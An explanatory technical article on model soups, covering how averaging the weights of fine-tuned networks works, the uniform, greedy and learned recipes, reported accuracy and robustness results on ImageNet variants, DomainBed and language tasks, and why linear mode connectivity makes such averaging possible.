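# Model soups and weight averaging of fine-tuned models: robustness, diversity and cost

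## What are model soups, and what does robustness to distribution shift mean?

A model soup is a single neural network whose weights are the average of the weights of several networks, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) coined the name and found that the average is often more accurate than the best of the individual networks, both on data similar to the training data and on data that differs from it. Once all the networks have been trained, running the average takes no more compute than running one of them.

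The weights of a network, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine the prediction f(x, θ) for an input x, such as an image. Training changes θ in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the examples. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large, varied dataset. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round that starts from the pretrained weights θ₀ and uses data for a particular task. The difference θ − θ₀ is the fine-tuning update.

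Fine-tuning requires choosing the learning rate (the size of each step), the number of passes over the data, the distortions applied to the images, and the random order of the examples. Practitioners usually run a sweep, in which they fine-tune once for each of many settings, measure every resulting network on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and keep only the best. They then measure the final score on a separate test set. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers usually use the official validation set as the test set, so Wortsman and colleagues held back about 2 percent of the training images for validation. Model soups use networks that a sweep would otherwise discard.

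### How fine-tuning can lower robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. In-distribution accuracy is measured on test data from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution accuracy on test data from a different one. Researchers studying model soups mostly use out-of-distribution accuracy to measure robustness.

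CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, shows how the two can diverge. CLIP is trained on images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together relative to those of mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, on ImageNet and compared it with the zero-shot original on ImageNet and five ImageNet variants.

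| Test set | What it contains | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new test set, collected by the original protocol | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 89.0 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the 1,000 classes | 60.9 | 57.9 |
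| ObjectNet | Objects from new viewpoints and on new backgrounds; 113 classes shared with ImageNet | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs, in 200 classes, that an older network misclassified | 77.7 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five variants | | 73.4 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet and lowered it by almost five on the variants. Among the variants, only ImageNet-V2, the closest imitation of the original, improved. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, report the same pattern for ViT-B/32, the smaller CLIP model used in most soup experiments. ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.4 to 75.9 percent, average accuracy on the variants fell from 48.7 to 44.2 percent, and again only ImageNet-V2 improved. They attribute the loss to cues that predict the label in the fine-tuning data but not elsewhere.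 If every red admiral butterfly in the training photographs sits on a flower, the network may learn to treat the flower as evidence for the butterfly.

The loss is common but not universal. In 2021 experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the model BASIC-L lost nearly eight points on the variants, while ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP with different pretraining data, gained 0.4. The learning rate also matters. For the CLIP model ViT-B/16, two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but out-of-distribution accuracies as much as 8 points apart. Validation data drawn from ImageNet can hardly reveal such a difference, so a practitioner who keeps the model with the best validation score may keep one that performs poorly under distribution shift.

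Some authors prefer a stricter measure called effective robustness, ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)). Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference data (here ImageNet), Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected from a model trained only on the reference data. A model can therefore gain accuracy on a variant and still lose effective robustness, if its ImageNet accuracy rose enough to predict a larger gain.

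Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In diversity shift, also called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs X differs between the training source S and the test target T, so p_S(X) ≠ p_T(X). For example, a network trained on photographs of lemons may be tested on drawings of lemons. In correlation shift, the dependence of labels Y on inputs changes, so p_S(Y|X) ≠ p_T(Y|X). For example, a colour that went with one label in training may go with another at test time. The distinction matters for soups because the theoretical case for averaging concerns diversity shift.

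### Two test beds

CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on the five variants is the first of two set-ups that recur in this literature. All five are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images after taking or drawing them, so results on them provide little evidence about robustness to images altered by an attacker. For the original soup study, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with 72 random combinations of settings, and they later released 70 of the resulting networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, still use those 70 and call ViT-B/32 on ImageNet the standard test bed for soups. Sharing these networks makes methods published years apart easy to compare, but agreement between their results is weaker evidence than if each study had trained its own.

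Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the other test bed, DomainBed, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It gathers seven image datasets, each showing the same classes in several domains, meaning styles or sources of image. The largest, DomainNet, has six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. The experimenter hides one domain, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the hidden one, then repeats this for each domain. On DomainNet, ordinary fine-tuning reached 60.6 percent with photographs hidden and 12.8 percent with quick drawings hidden, and averaged 41.2 percent over all six.

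The design forces a decision about validation data. Each method gets 20 random settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing among them:

- Take the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, and take the setting that does best on the domains left out.
- Use labelled images from the hidden test domain. The authors call this rule an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, since in practice nobody has those images.

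For ordinary training, the average over all datasets rose from 67.0 percent with the first rule to 68.9 percent with the oracle. Soup papers that use DomainBed generally follow the first rule, and *Model Ratatouille* (2022) also uses it to choose which networks to average.

In the original DomainBed experiments, none of eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under equal conditions. By 2022, according to Ramé and colleagues, the best method on the benchmark was averaging weights from different points in a single training run, which is why researchers also tested soups on DomainBed.

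Two of the seven datasets are synthetic, and most soup papers use only the five real ones: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. In Colored MNIST, a synthetic two-class task with coloured digits, the link between colour and label reverses in one domain. When that domain was the hidden one, ordinary training scored 10 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The five real datasets contain little of this kind of shift, since changing the domain alters the images but probably not their correct labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned how realistic some of the tasks are, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few.

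### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Suppose a sweep has produced k networks with weights θ₁, …, θₖ. There are two simple ways to combine them. An output ensemble runs each network on the input and averages the predictions:

f_ensemble(x) = (1/k) · [f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θₖ)]

A soup averages the weights once, in advance, and then runs a single network:

f_soup(x) = f(x, (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k)

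The ensemble needs k forward passes (complete computations from input to output) for every input, while the soup needs one. The networks combined in an ensemble or a soup are called its members.

Ensembles gain accuracy when their members err on different inputs, because the correct members can then outweigh the wrong one. It is less obvious why a soup, which averages weights instead of outputs, should work. The two methods give identical predictions if fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, but in general they differ. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the two networks' outputs also returns the input, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 0, and that network always returns zero. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually avoid this collapse because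 the loss tends to stay low along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity.

### Four kinds of cost

Claims about the resources soups require are hard to compare because authors count different things. Wortsman and colleagues tabulate the memory and computation each method needs at the time of use, which are the same for a soup of any size as for one network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues count the checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that a method requires, which is 70 for the uniform soup, the equal average of all available members. Both figures are correct. This section lists four resource requirements separately for a sweep of k runs.

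| Method | Training | Storing | Choosing | Running, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | k runs | 1 network | k validation tests | 1 pass |
| Output ensemble of all k | k runs | k networks, permanently | none | k passes |
| Uniform soup | k runs | k networks or a running sum, then 1 | none | 1 pass |
| Greedy soup | k runs | k networks, then 1 | up to 2k − 1 validation tests | 1 pass |

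A greedy soup adds models in order of validation accuracy and keeps only those that do not lower the soup's validation accuracy. For 72 models, this takes at most 143 passes over the validation set, which is little compute compared with 72 rounds of fine-tuning. Unlike a uniform soup, a greedy soup requires labelled validation data.

The disagreement is about training. A soup needs no additional training if someone has already run a hyperparameter sweep, but it does if they would otherwise have fine-tuned once with sensible settings. For a large language model, the extra runs may be infeasible. Even after a sweep, the other potential members may be gone, because model repositories typically keep only the best version, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out. A method that starts from one checkpoint avoids the extra runs and the extra storage, but only if finding a good checkpoint did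 not itself take a sweep. Inference uses compute on every input, so it matters most for a model with many users.

### From iterate averaging to language models

Weight averaging is much older than model soups. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 studied averaging over the successive steps of a single optimization run, which *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, treats as an early case of merging. In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks with stochastic weight averaging, which averages checkpoints from one training run. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) places this method near the start of modern work on merging. In 2020 two groups studied averaging across separate runs. Frankle and colleagues found that averaging two ImageNet networks trained from the same random start, but with the data in a different order, gives a network that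 does no better than guessing. If the two networks share an early stretch of training, however, they can be averaged without losing accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks can also be averaged if they start from the same pretrained weights. In 2022, model soups extended averaging to many networks trained with different settings.

By 2025, language model developers were using weight averaging in training, often in forms looser than a strict model soup. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) comes close to the original idea. It ran a late phase of pretraining three times with the data in different orders, and the average equalled or beat the best single run for all six data mixtures tested. *Command A* (2025) describes a weighted average of models specialised in different domains, and reports that more complicated merging methods brought no significant improvement. *Model Merging in Pre-training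 of Large Language Models* (2025) studies merging successive checkpoints of one run. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also merged independent runs, using two on separate subsets of the data, while *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averaged the last six checkpoints of pretraining, giving more weight to the later ones. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged checkpoints but kept an unmerged one as its primary base model.

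## How is a soup made, and how much does it gain?

Soup recipes differ in which models they include and how much each one counts. Wortsman and colleagues described three recipes in 2022, and most later methods modify one of them.

### The uniform, greedy and learned recipes

Each weight in the uniform soup, (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k, is the mean of the corresponding weights in its k members. All members count equally, regardless of how well they perform.

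The greedy soup uses validation data to leave out members that do harm:

1. Measure the validation accuracy of every member and sort the members from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best member.
3. Take the next member and compute the equal average of it and all the members already in the soup.
4. If this average is at least as accurate on the validation data as the current soup, keep the new member. Otherwise discard it.
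5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every member has had one trial.

If S is the set of members kept so far and θ_S is the average of their weights, the rule keeps member i when ValAcc(θ_{S∪{i}}) ≥ ValAcc(θ_S). The soup starts from the best member and no addition can lower its validation accuracy, so it is at least as accurate as that member on the validation data. This guarantee does not extend to test data, let alone data from another distribution.

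The learned soup gives each member its own coefficient αᵢ and finds the coefficients by gradient descent on the validation examples (xⱼ, yⱼ):

minimise over α and β: Σⱼ ℓ(β · f(xⱼ, α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ), yⱼ)

Here ℓ is the loss, f gives the network's raw class scores, and β adjusts how confident the predictions are. A softmax keeps the coefficients positive and makes them add up to one. The optimisation changes only the coefficients and β, not the members' weights. A finer version gives each layer of the network its own set of coefficients. The optimisation needs a lot of memory because it keeps all the members loaded at once.

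### A greedy soup worked by hand

Suppose a sweep has produced four models, A, B, C and D, with validation accuracies of 80.0, 79.7, 79.5 and 78.9 percent. This example shows the averaging for one weight, which is 0.30 in A, 0.36 in B, 0.90 in C and 0.42 in D. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Members averaged | Value of the weight | Validation accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
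| 1 | A | 0.30 | 80.0 | Start with A |
| 2 | A, B | 0.33 | 80.6 | Keep B |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.52 | 79.8 | Reject C |
| 4 | A, B, D | 0.36 | 80.8 | Keep D |

The finished soup is (A + B + D)/3. The greedy procedure included D, the least accurate of the four models, and rejected C because it does not average well with A and B. A uniform soup would have included C and set the weight to 0.495. The greedy procedure used seven validation tests, four to sort the models and three to try additions. It never retested C, although C might have helped once D was in the soup.

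### The original CLIP experiment

In the original study, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 networks. They drew learning rates at random between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, trained for 4 to 16 passes over the data, and varied the image distortions and several other settings. The greedy soup included five of these networks. The table lists the methods from most to least robust. "Best" and "second-best" refer to ImageNet accuracy, and the last column shows the average over the five ImageNet variants.

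| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup, members tried in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned soup, separate coefficients per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Output ensemble of all members | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Output ensemble with greedy selection | 81.90 | 49.44 |
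| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single network | 79.89 | 43.87 |

Compared with the best single network, the greedy soup gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the variants. The uniform soup lost 0.4 points on ImageNet but gained 3.6 on the variants, making it the most robust method in the table. The greedy soup probably gained less on the variants because its recipe chooses members by their effect on ImageNet accuracy. Greedy selection had a similar effect on the output ensembles, raising their ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and lowering their out-of-distribution accuracy by 1.3.

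The soup's gain on the variants also depends on which single network it is compared with. The second-best network was within half a point of the best on ImageNet but four points behind it on the variants. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the 70 released networks again, the out-of-distribution accuracy of the single networks they list ranged from 36.7 to 50.7 percent. The most robust of these matched the greedy soup on the variants, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 78.1 percent, so choosing a network by ImageNet validation accuracy would have missed it. On this test bed, the greedy soup's contribution was to combine that robustness with high ImageNet accuracy, without any labelled data from the variants.

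Small soups also helped. Wortsman and colleagues trained three networks, varying only how strongly the training images were distorted. The members scored 76.4, 78.8 and 79.1 percent on ImageNet and between 43.2 and 43.8 percent on the variants. Their average scored 80.2 and 48.0 percent, about the same as the best of the 72 sweep networks. The team also used distillation, training a new network to imitate the output ensemble of the three. It reached only 79.8 percent on ImageNet and 45.6 percent on the variants, and training it took about as much compute as training the members. When two members differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the examples, averaging them gained about half a point on ImageNet and 1.4 points on the variants.

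### Larger image models

ALIGN, which is similar to CLIP, gave a comparable result. The greedy soup kept five of the 12 fine-tuned networks and beat the best single network by 0.5 points on ImageNet. The uniform soup also beat the best single network, which Wortsman and colleagues observed only when all the members were accurate. Failures were usually caused by high learning rates, which produced less accurate members. Averaging those members with others often gave a network with high error.

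The most demanding test used ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on JFT-3B, a private Google image collection. The researchers had already tuned its settings by hand to get the best single network, so there was little left to gain. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 networks and reached 90.94 percent on ImageNet, against 90.72 percent for the network with the best validation accuracy, a difference of about 110 correct answers on the 50,000 test images. This beat the previous record of 90.88 percent. Average accuracy on the variants rose from 84.38 to 85.02 percent, and the improvement was statistically significant on every test set except ObjectNet. An output ensemble with greedy selection scored 90.93 percent on ImageNet but only 84.33 percent on the variants.

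BASIC-L showed similar gains. A greedy soup from a sweep of 20 runs raised its ImageNet accuracy from 90.83 to 90.98 percent and its out-of-distribution accuracy from 85.63 to 86.40 percent. The soups of these large models removed 2 to 5 percent of the remaining errors, but their absolute gains were far smaller than those of the small CLIP model. Pretraining data also mattered. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is smaller and less varied than CLIP's data, benefited less from the greedy soup than the CLIP version did under the same search.

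The models in a soup can be fine-tuned on different datasets. In another experiment, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the original CLIP model with six versions fine-tuned on different image datasets, then tested the result on CIFAR-100, which none of them had been trained on. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher than with the original model alone, but the choice of models made a large difference.

### Text classification

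The gains on language tasks were much smaller. Wortsman and colleagues tested five older language models, two sizes of BERT (2018) and three of T5 (2019), on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned each model 32 times per task. The greedy soup beat the best single network in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task and equalled it in the rest.

| Model and task | Best single network | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
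|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 88.3 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| BERT-base, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| T5-base, grammaticality (CoLA) | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |
| T5-base, sentiment (SST-2) | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| T5-large, entailment (RTE) | 82.7 | 50.2 | 84.8 |

Even the largest gain, 2.1 points for T5-large on RTE, is only about six of the 277 validation examples. All these scores come from the GLUE validation sets, and the paper describes no other held-out data for choosing the members. If the same examples were used both to choose the members and to score the soup, a greedy soup could not have scored below its best member, and some of the gains may be luck.

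The uniform soups never beat the best single network and sometimes collapsed completely, plausibly because the sweep's learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, far more widely than in the CLIP experiment. A uniform soup is therefore reasonable only when the sweep is already limited to settings that work.

### Learning the coefficients with less memory

The learned soup was slow and needed a great deal of memory. For the 72 CLIP networks, it took 249 gigabytes and about two hours. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU*, reduced both costs with a method called MEHL-Soup. It describes the soup by its distance from the uniform average θ̄:

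θ = θ̄ + α₁(θ₁ − θ̄) + … + αₖ(θₖ − θ̄)

The effect of changing αᵢ on the loss is then the dot product of the gradient of the loss at the soup and θᵢ − θ̄. The gradient is the same for all members, so one forward and backward pass through a single network is enough to update any number of coefficients. MEHL-Soup also loads only some members at a time, 18 in the CLIP experiment, and updates their coefficients while the others stay fixed. This brought memory down to 18 gigabytes and construction time to 13 minutes. A greedy soup took 58 minutes on the same machine but needed only 3 gigabytes.

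The formula also allows the αᵢ to be negative or greater than one, so the soup can move away from a member as well as towards it. The weights on all members still add up to one.

On the 72 CLIP networks, MEHL-Soup reached 81.20 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.03 for the greedy soup and 80.88 for the original learned soup. With separate coefficients for each layer, it reached 81.62 percent, better than the output ensemble of all 72. With eight networks of the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14, the best single network reached 85.48 percent, the greedy soup 85.64 and the layer-wise MEHL-Soup 86.03, slightly below the output ensemble's 86.10.

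Learning the coefficients also made better use of mediocre models. When Li and colleagues removed the 42 most accurate CLIP networks from the pool, the greedy soup's accuracy fell to 79.70 percent, while the layer-wise MEHL-Soup's fell only to 81.01 percent.

These results are all in-distribution, and Li and colleagues report no accuracy on the ImageNet variants. In the 2022 experiment, learning separate coefficients for each layer raised ImageNet accuracy by half a point but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.2 points. Fitting the coefficients more closely to ImageNet validation data may therefore do little for robustness.

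### Searching with data from the shifted distribution

An obvious response is to choose the soup with different validation data. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, tested this with a simple search that needs only two fine-tuned networks, ω₁ and ω₂, and the pretrained network ω_P:

1. Average the two fine-tuned networks to get a third candidate, ω₃.
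2. Move each candidate along the line through the pretrained network, using ω + λ(ω_P − ω). Positive values of λ move it towards the pretrained weights and negative values away from them. Try eight values between −0.8 and 0.8, and replace the candidate if validation accuracy improves.
3. Average the three resulting candidates to get a fourth.
4. Repeat step 2 for all four candidates with much smaller moves, between −0.04 and 0.04.
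5. Keep the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.

The search tries 56 moves and tests each on validation images, without any training. Its result is only loosely a soup because it can include pretrained weights. Buades and Lisani ran the search on CLIP ViT-B/32, using validation images from ImageNet or one of three variants, and measured final accuracy on separate images. One of their baselines was Model Stock, which uses a fixed geometric formula to set how far to move the average of the fine-tuned networks back towards the pretrained weights.

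| Method | Source of validation images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on ImageNet-A, -R and -Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | none | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned network | none | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Equal average of the two | none | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
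| Search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

The search did worse than Model Stock on both ImageNet and the variants when it was guided by ImageNet images. It gained about three points over Model Stock on the variants when guided by images from a variant, but lost between two and eight on ImageNet. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the new labels than from the search procedure.

Using labelled images from the test distribution resembles the oracle rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rejected for DomainBed. Accuracy on variants that did not guide the search is fairer evidence. With validation images from ImageNet-Sketch, the search reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet-A, against 32.4 for Model Stock, and 71.3 percent on ImageNet-R, against 67.1. A few labelled images from one kind of shift helped with other kinds, at least among variants of ImageNet. The search is an option for someone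 who can collect such images and accept some loss of ImageNet accuracy.

### Changing the average without using data

Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, instead set the weighting without any data. They start from the fact that a computer can build a uniform soup one member at a time:

wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ − (1/i)(wᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

This update has the same form as a gradient descent step, with wᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ as the gradient and 1/i as the learning rate. Lee and Ngo replace the plain step with more elaborate optimisers, such as AdamW, and go through the members several times, which produces a different kind of average computed only from the members' weights.

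They tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with 30 members each trained on only some of the classes. With five classes per member, the best member scored 49.7 percent on all ten, the uniform soup 96.6, the greedy soup 95.2 and the AdamW version 97.1. With only three classes per member, the best member scored 29.9 percent, the uniform soup 84.8, the greedy soup 66.3 and the AdamW version 88.3.

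The greedy soup may have done poorly because the greedy rule tries each model only once. Adding a model trained on different classes may lower accuracy at first and raise it only after several more models have been added. This case is unusual because the models in an ordinary sweep are all trained on the same classes, but it shows that greedy selection can be harmful even when the validation data covers everything the soup must do.

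### Other tests from 2026

Several projects in 2026 made their own soups instead of reusing the 2022 networks. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) includes ordinary greedy soups as a baseline for a method that uses unlabelled images. The greedy soup scored 79.34 percent on ImageNet, compared with 79.05 for its best member, and gained up to 2.4 points on the other test sets, which include artificially corrupted images. In *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026), a study of photographs from the Mekong Delta, the uniform and greedy soups both beat every individual network. The uniform soup scored 72.36 percent, 0.13 points more than the greedy soup, a difference too small to favour either recipe.

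Language model developers also report gains. *Limite 1B* (2026) trained three runs from one base model on about six billion tokens of high-quality text, with different data orders and learning rates. The uniform soup solved more problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, than the base model or any of the three runs. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) applies soups to unlearning, making a language model forget particular material while keeping its other abilities. A greedy soup that gave better members more weight had the highest combined score in three comparisons. It scored 7.02, 6.70 and 7.02, against 6.74, 5.40 and 6.97 with the usual equal weights.

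Few of these reports compare the gain with the variation between repeated runs. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) do so for a reranker, a model that reorders keyword search results to put the most relevant documents first. They fine-tuned the same 3.2-billion-parameter model four times with the same recipe. Three of the runs also used the same random seed and differed only in hardware and processing details. The released model is the equal average of the four. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model orders the top ten results.

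| Benchmark | Mean of the four runs | Standard deviation between runs | Best run | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning (5 collections) | 0.640 | 0.001 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| BEIR (7 collections) | 0.544 | 0.001 | 0.545 | 0.547 |

On TREC, the soup gained 0.001 over the average run, no more than the variation between runs, and only matched the best one. On BEIR, it gained 0.003 and beat all four runs, but more than a third of that gain came from one collection, SciFact. Lin and colleagues describe the gains as close to the noise. The soup also did not show the CLIP pattern of larger gains under distribution shift. It gained 0 to 0.003 on the four BEIR collections that they consider outside the domain of the fine-tuning data, and 0.002 to 0.007 on the other three.

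*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a similar result for an encoder that classifies inputs in a single pass. Soups of two networks that differed only in random seed gained 0.4 points over the mean of their members (95 percent confidence interval −0.2 to 0.9), and soups of four gained 0.3 points (−0.6 to 1.3). Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the test set had only 743 items, so the experiment could have missed a gain as large as the half point that two-seed soups gave CLIP on ImageNet. Two networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 9.5 percent of the test items, while a soup of two disagreed with each of its members on 5.2 percent.

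## Why can the weights of separate models be averaged at all?

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, with nonlinear functions in between, so averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a useless one. It usually does when the networks were trained separately from scratch. Fine-tuned networks are an exception, mainly because they start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them.

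### Two networks with their neurons in a different order

A simple example network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values.

| Network | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
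| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's neurons | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose two networks, A and B, both compute the absolute value of x. In A, neuron 1 handles positive inputs and neuron 2 handles negative ones, while in B the roles are reversed. Averaging their weights cancels them out, so the resulting network no longer computes the absolute value, although averaging their outputs would give the right answer for every input.

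The neurons within a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the network's output. A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orders, more than 3.6 million for ten neurons, and two networks trained from different random starts are unlikely to end up with the same one. Researchers can reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), averaging typically fails on the raw weights but often works after this alignment. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models and in the CLIP models in soup experiments, can also be rearranged in other ways without changing their output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these rearrangements to align such networks more closely.

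Very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered before averaging. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that independently trained networks could be averaged without reordering if they were wide enough and the averaged network's class scores were rescaled. Each layer of the averaged network then produced roughly a weighted sum of that layer's outputs in the two originals, so the result behaved like an ensemble. Earlier work had needed both reordering and extreme width, for example 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20, a small image network.

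Avoiding the problem takes less computation for the members of a soup. They all inherit their neuron order from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning probably changes the weights too little to reassign the neurons' roles.

### Linear mode connectivity

To find out whether two networks can be averaged, researchers measure the error at points along the straight line between their weights. If E(θ) is the error of a network with weights θ, the barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ is

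barrier = max over α of E((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − ½ · [E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)], with α between 0 and 1

The two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, checked 30 values of α and treated barriers below 2 percent as zero. They used this measure to find out how much training two networks must share:

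1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and random image distortions.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished networks.

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed for connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
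| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Without any shared training, accuracy collapsed to guessing on CIFAR-10, as it had on ImageNet. Because copies made later have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so what mattered was the state of the network at the split rather than the number of remaining steps.

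*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with much smaller disturbances. Early in training, even a tiny change to the weights reliably sent otherwise identical runs to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on.

Pretraining can be seen as a very long stretch of shared training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet in separate runs on chest X-rays (CheXpert) and on three domains of DomainNet. They generally found no barrier between two runs on the same data, and some points on the line between them were slightly better than either end. This held even for quick drawings, which look very different from the pretraining photographs. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them, even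 when both runs started from the same weights.

The table shows the distance between the weights of two finished networks.

| Target data | Both fine-tuned from the pretrained network | Both trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

On the DomainNet tasks, the fine-tuned networks were about four times closer together than those trained from random weights. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on the X-rays the networks trained from random weights were only about a quarter further apart than the fine-tuned ones and still had a barrier between them. The fine-tuned networks also had much more similar internal features and made more of the same mistakes. Averaging is safer when networks have similar features, but it can correct less when they make the same mistakes.

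### Why a soup resembles an output ensemble

A low barrier only means that averaging does little harm. To see why it might help, it is useful to compare the soup with the output ensemble of the same members. Let θ̄ be the average of k members, and let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ be the difference between member i and the average. If that difference is small, a Taylor expansion around θ̄ gives the member's output:

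f(x, θᵢ) = f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄) · Δᵢ + O(‖Δᵢ‖²)

The gradient ∇f contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The last term stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as the squared distance. Averaging this equation over all members turns the left side into the output ensemble. On the right, the linear terms add up to ∇f · (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k, which is zero because differences from an average always sum to zero. What remains is

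f_ensemble(x) = f_soup(x) + O(Δ²)

where Δ is the largest distance between any member and the average. Ramé and colleagues call the need to keep this distance small "locality".

The earlier toy network, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, shows the effect. Suppose a = b = 1 + d in one member and a = b = 1 − d in the other. The ensemble multiplies the input by 1 + d², and the soup multiplies it by 1. With d = 1, the ensemble's output is twice the soup's. With d = 0.1, the members are ten times closer together and the gap is a hundred times smaller, at 1 percent of the soup's output.

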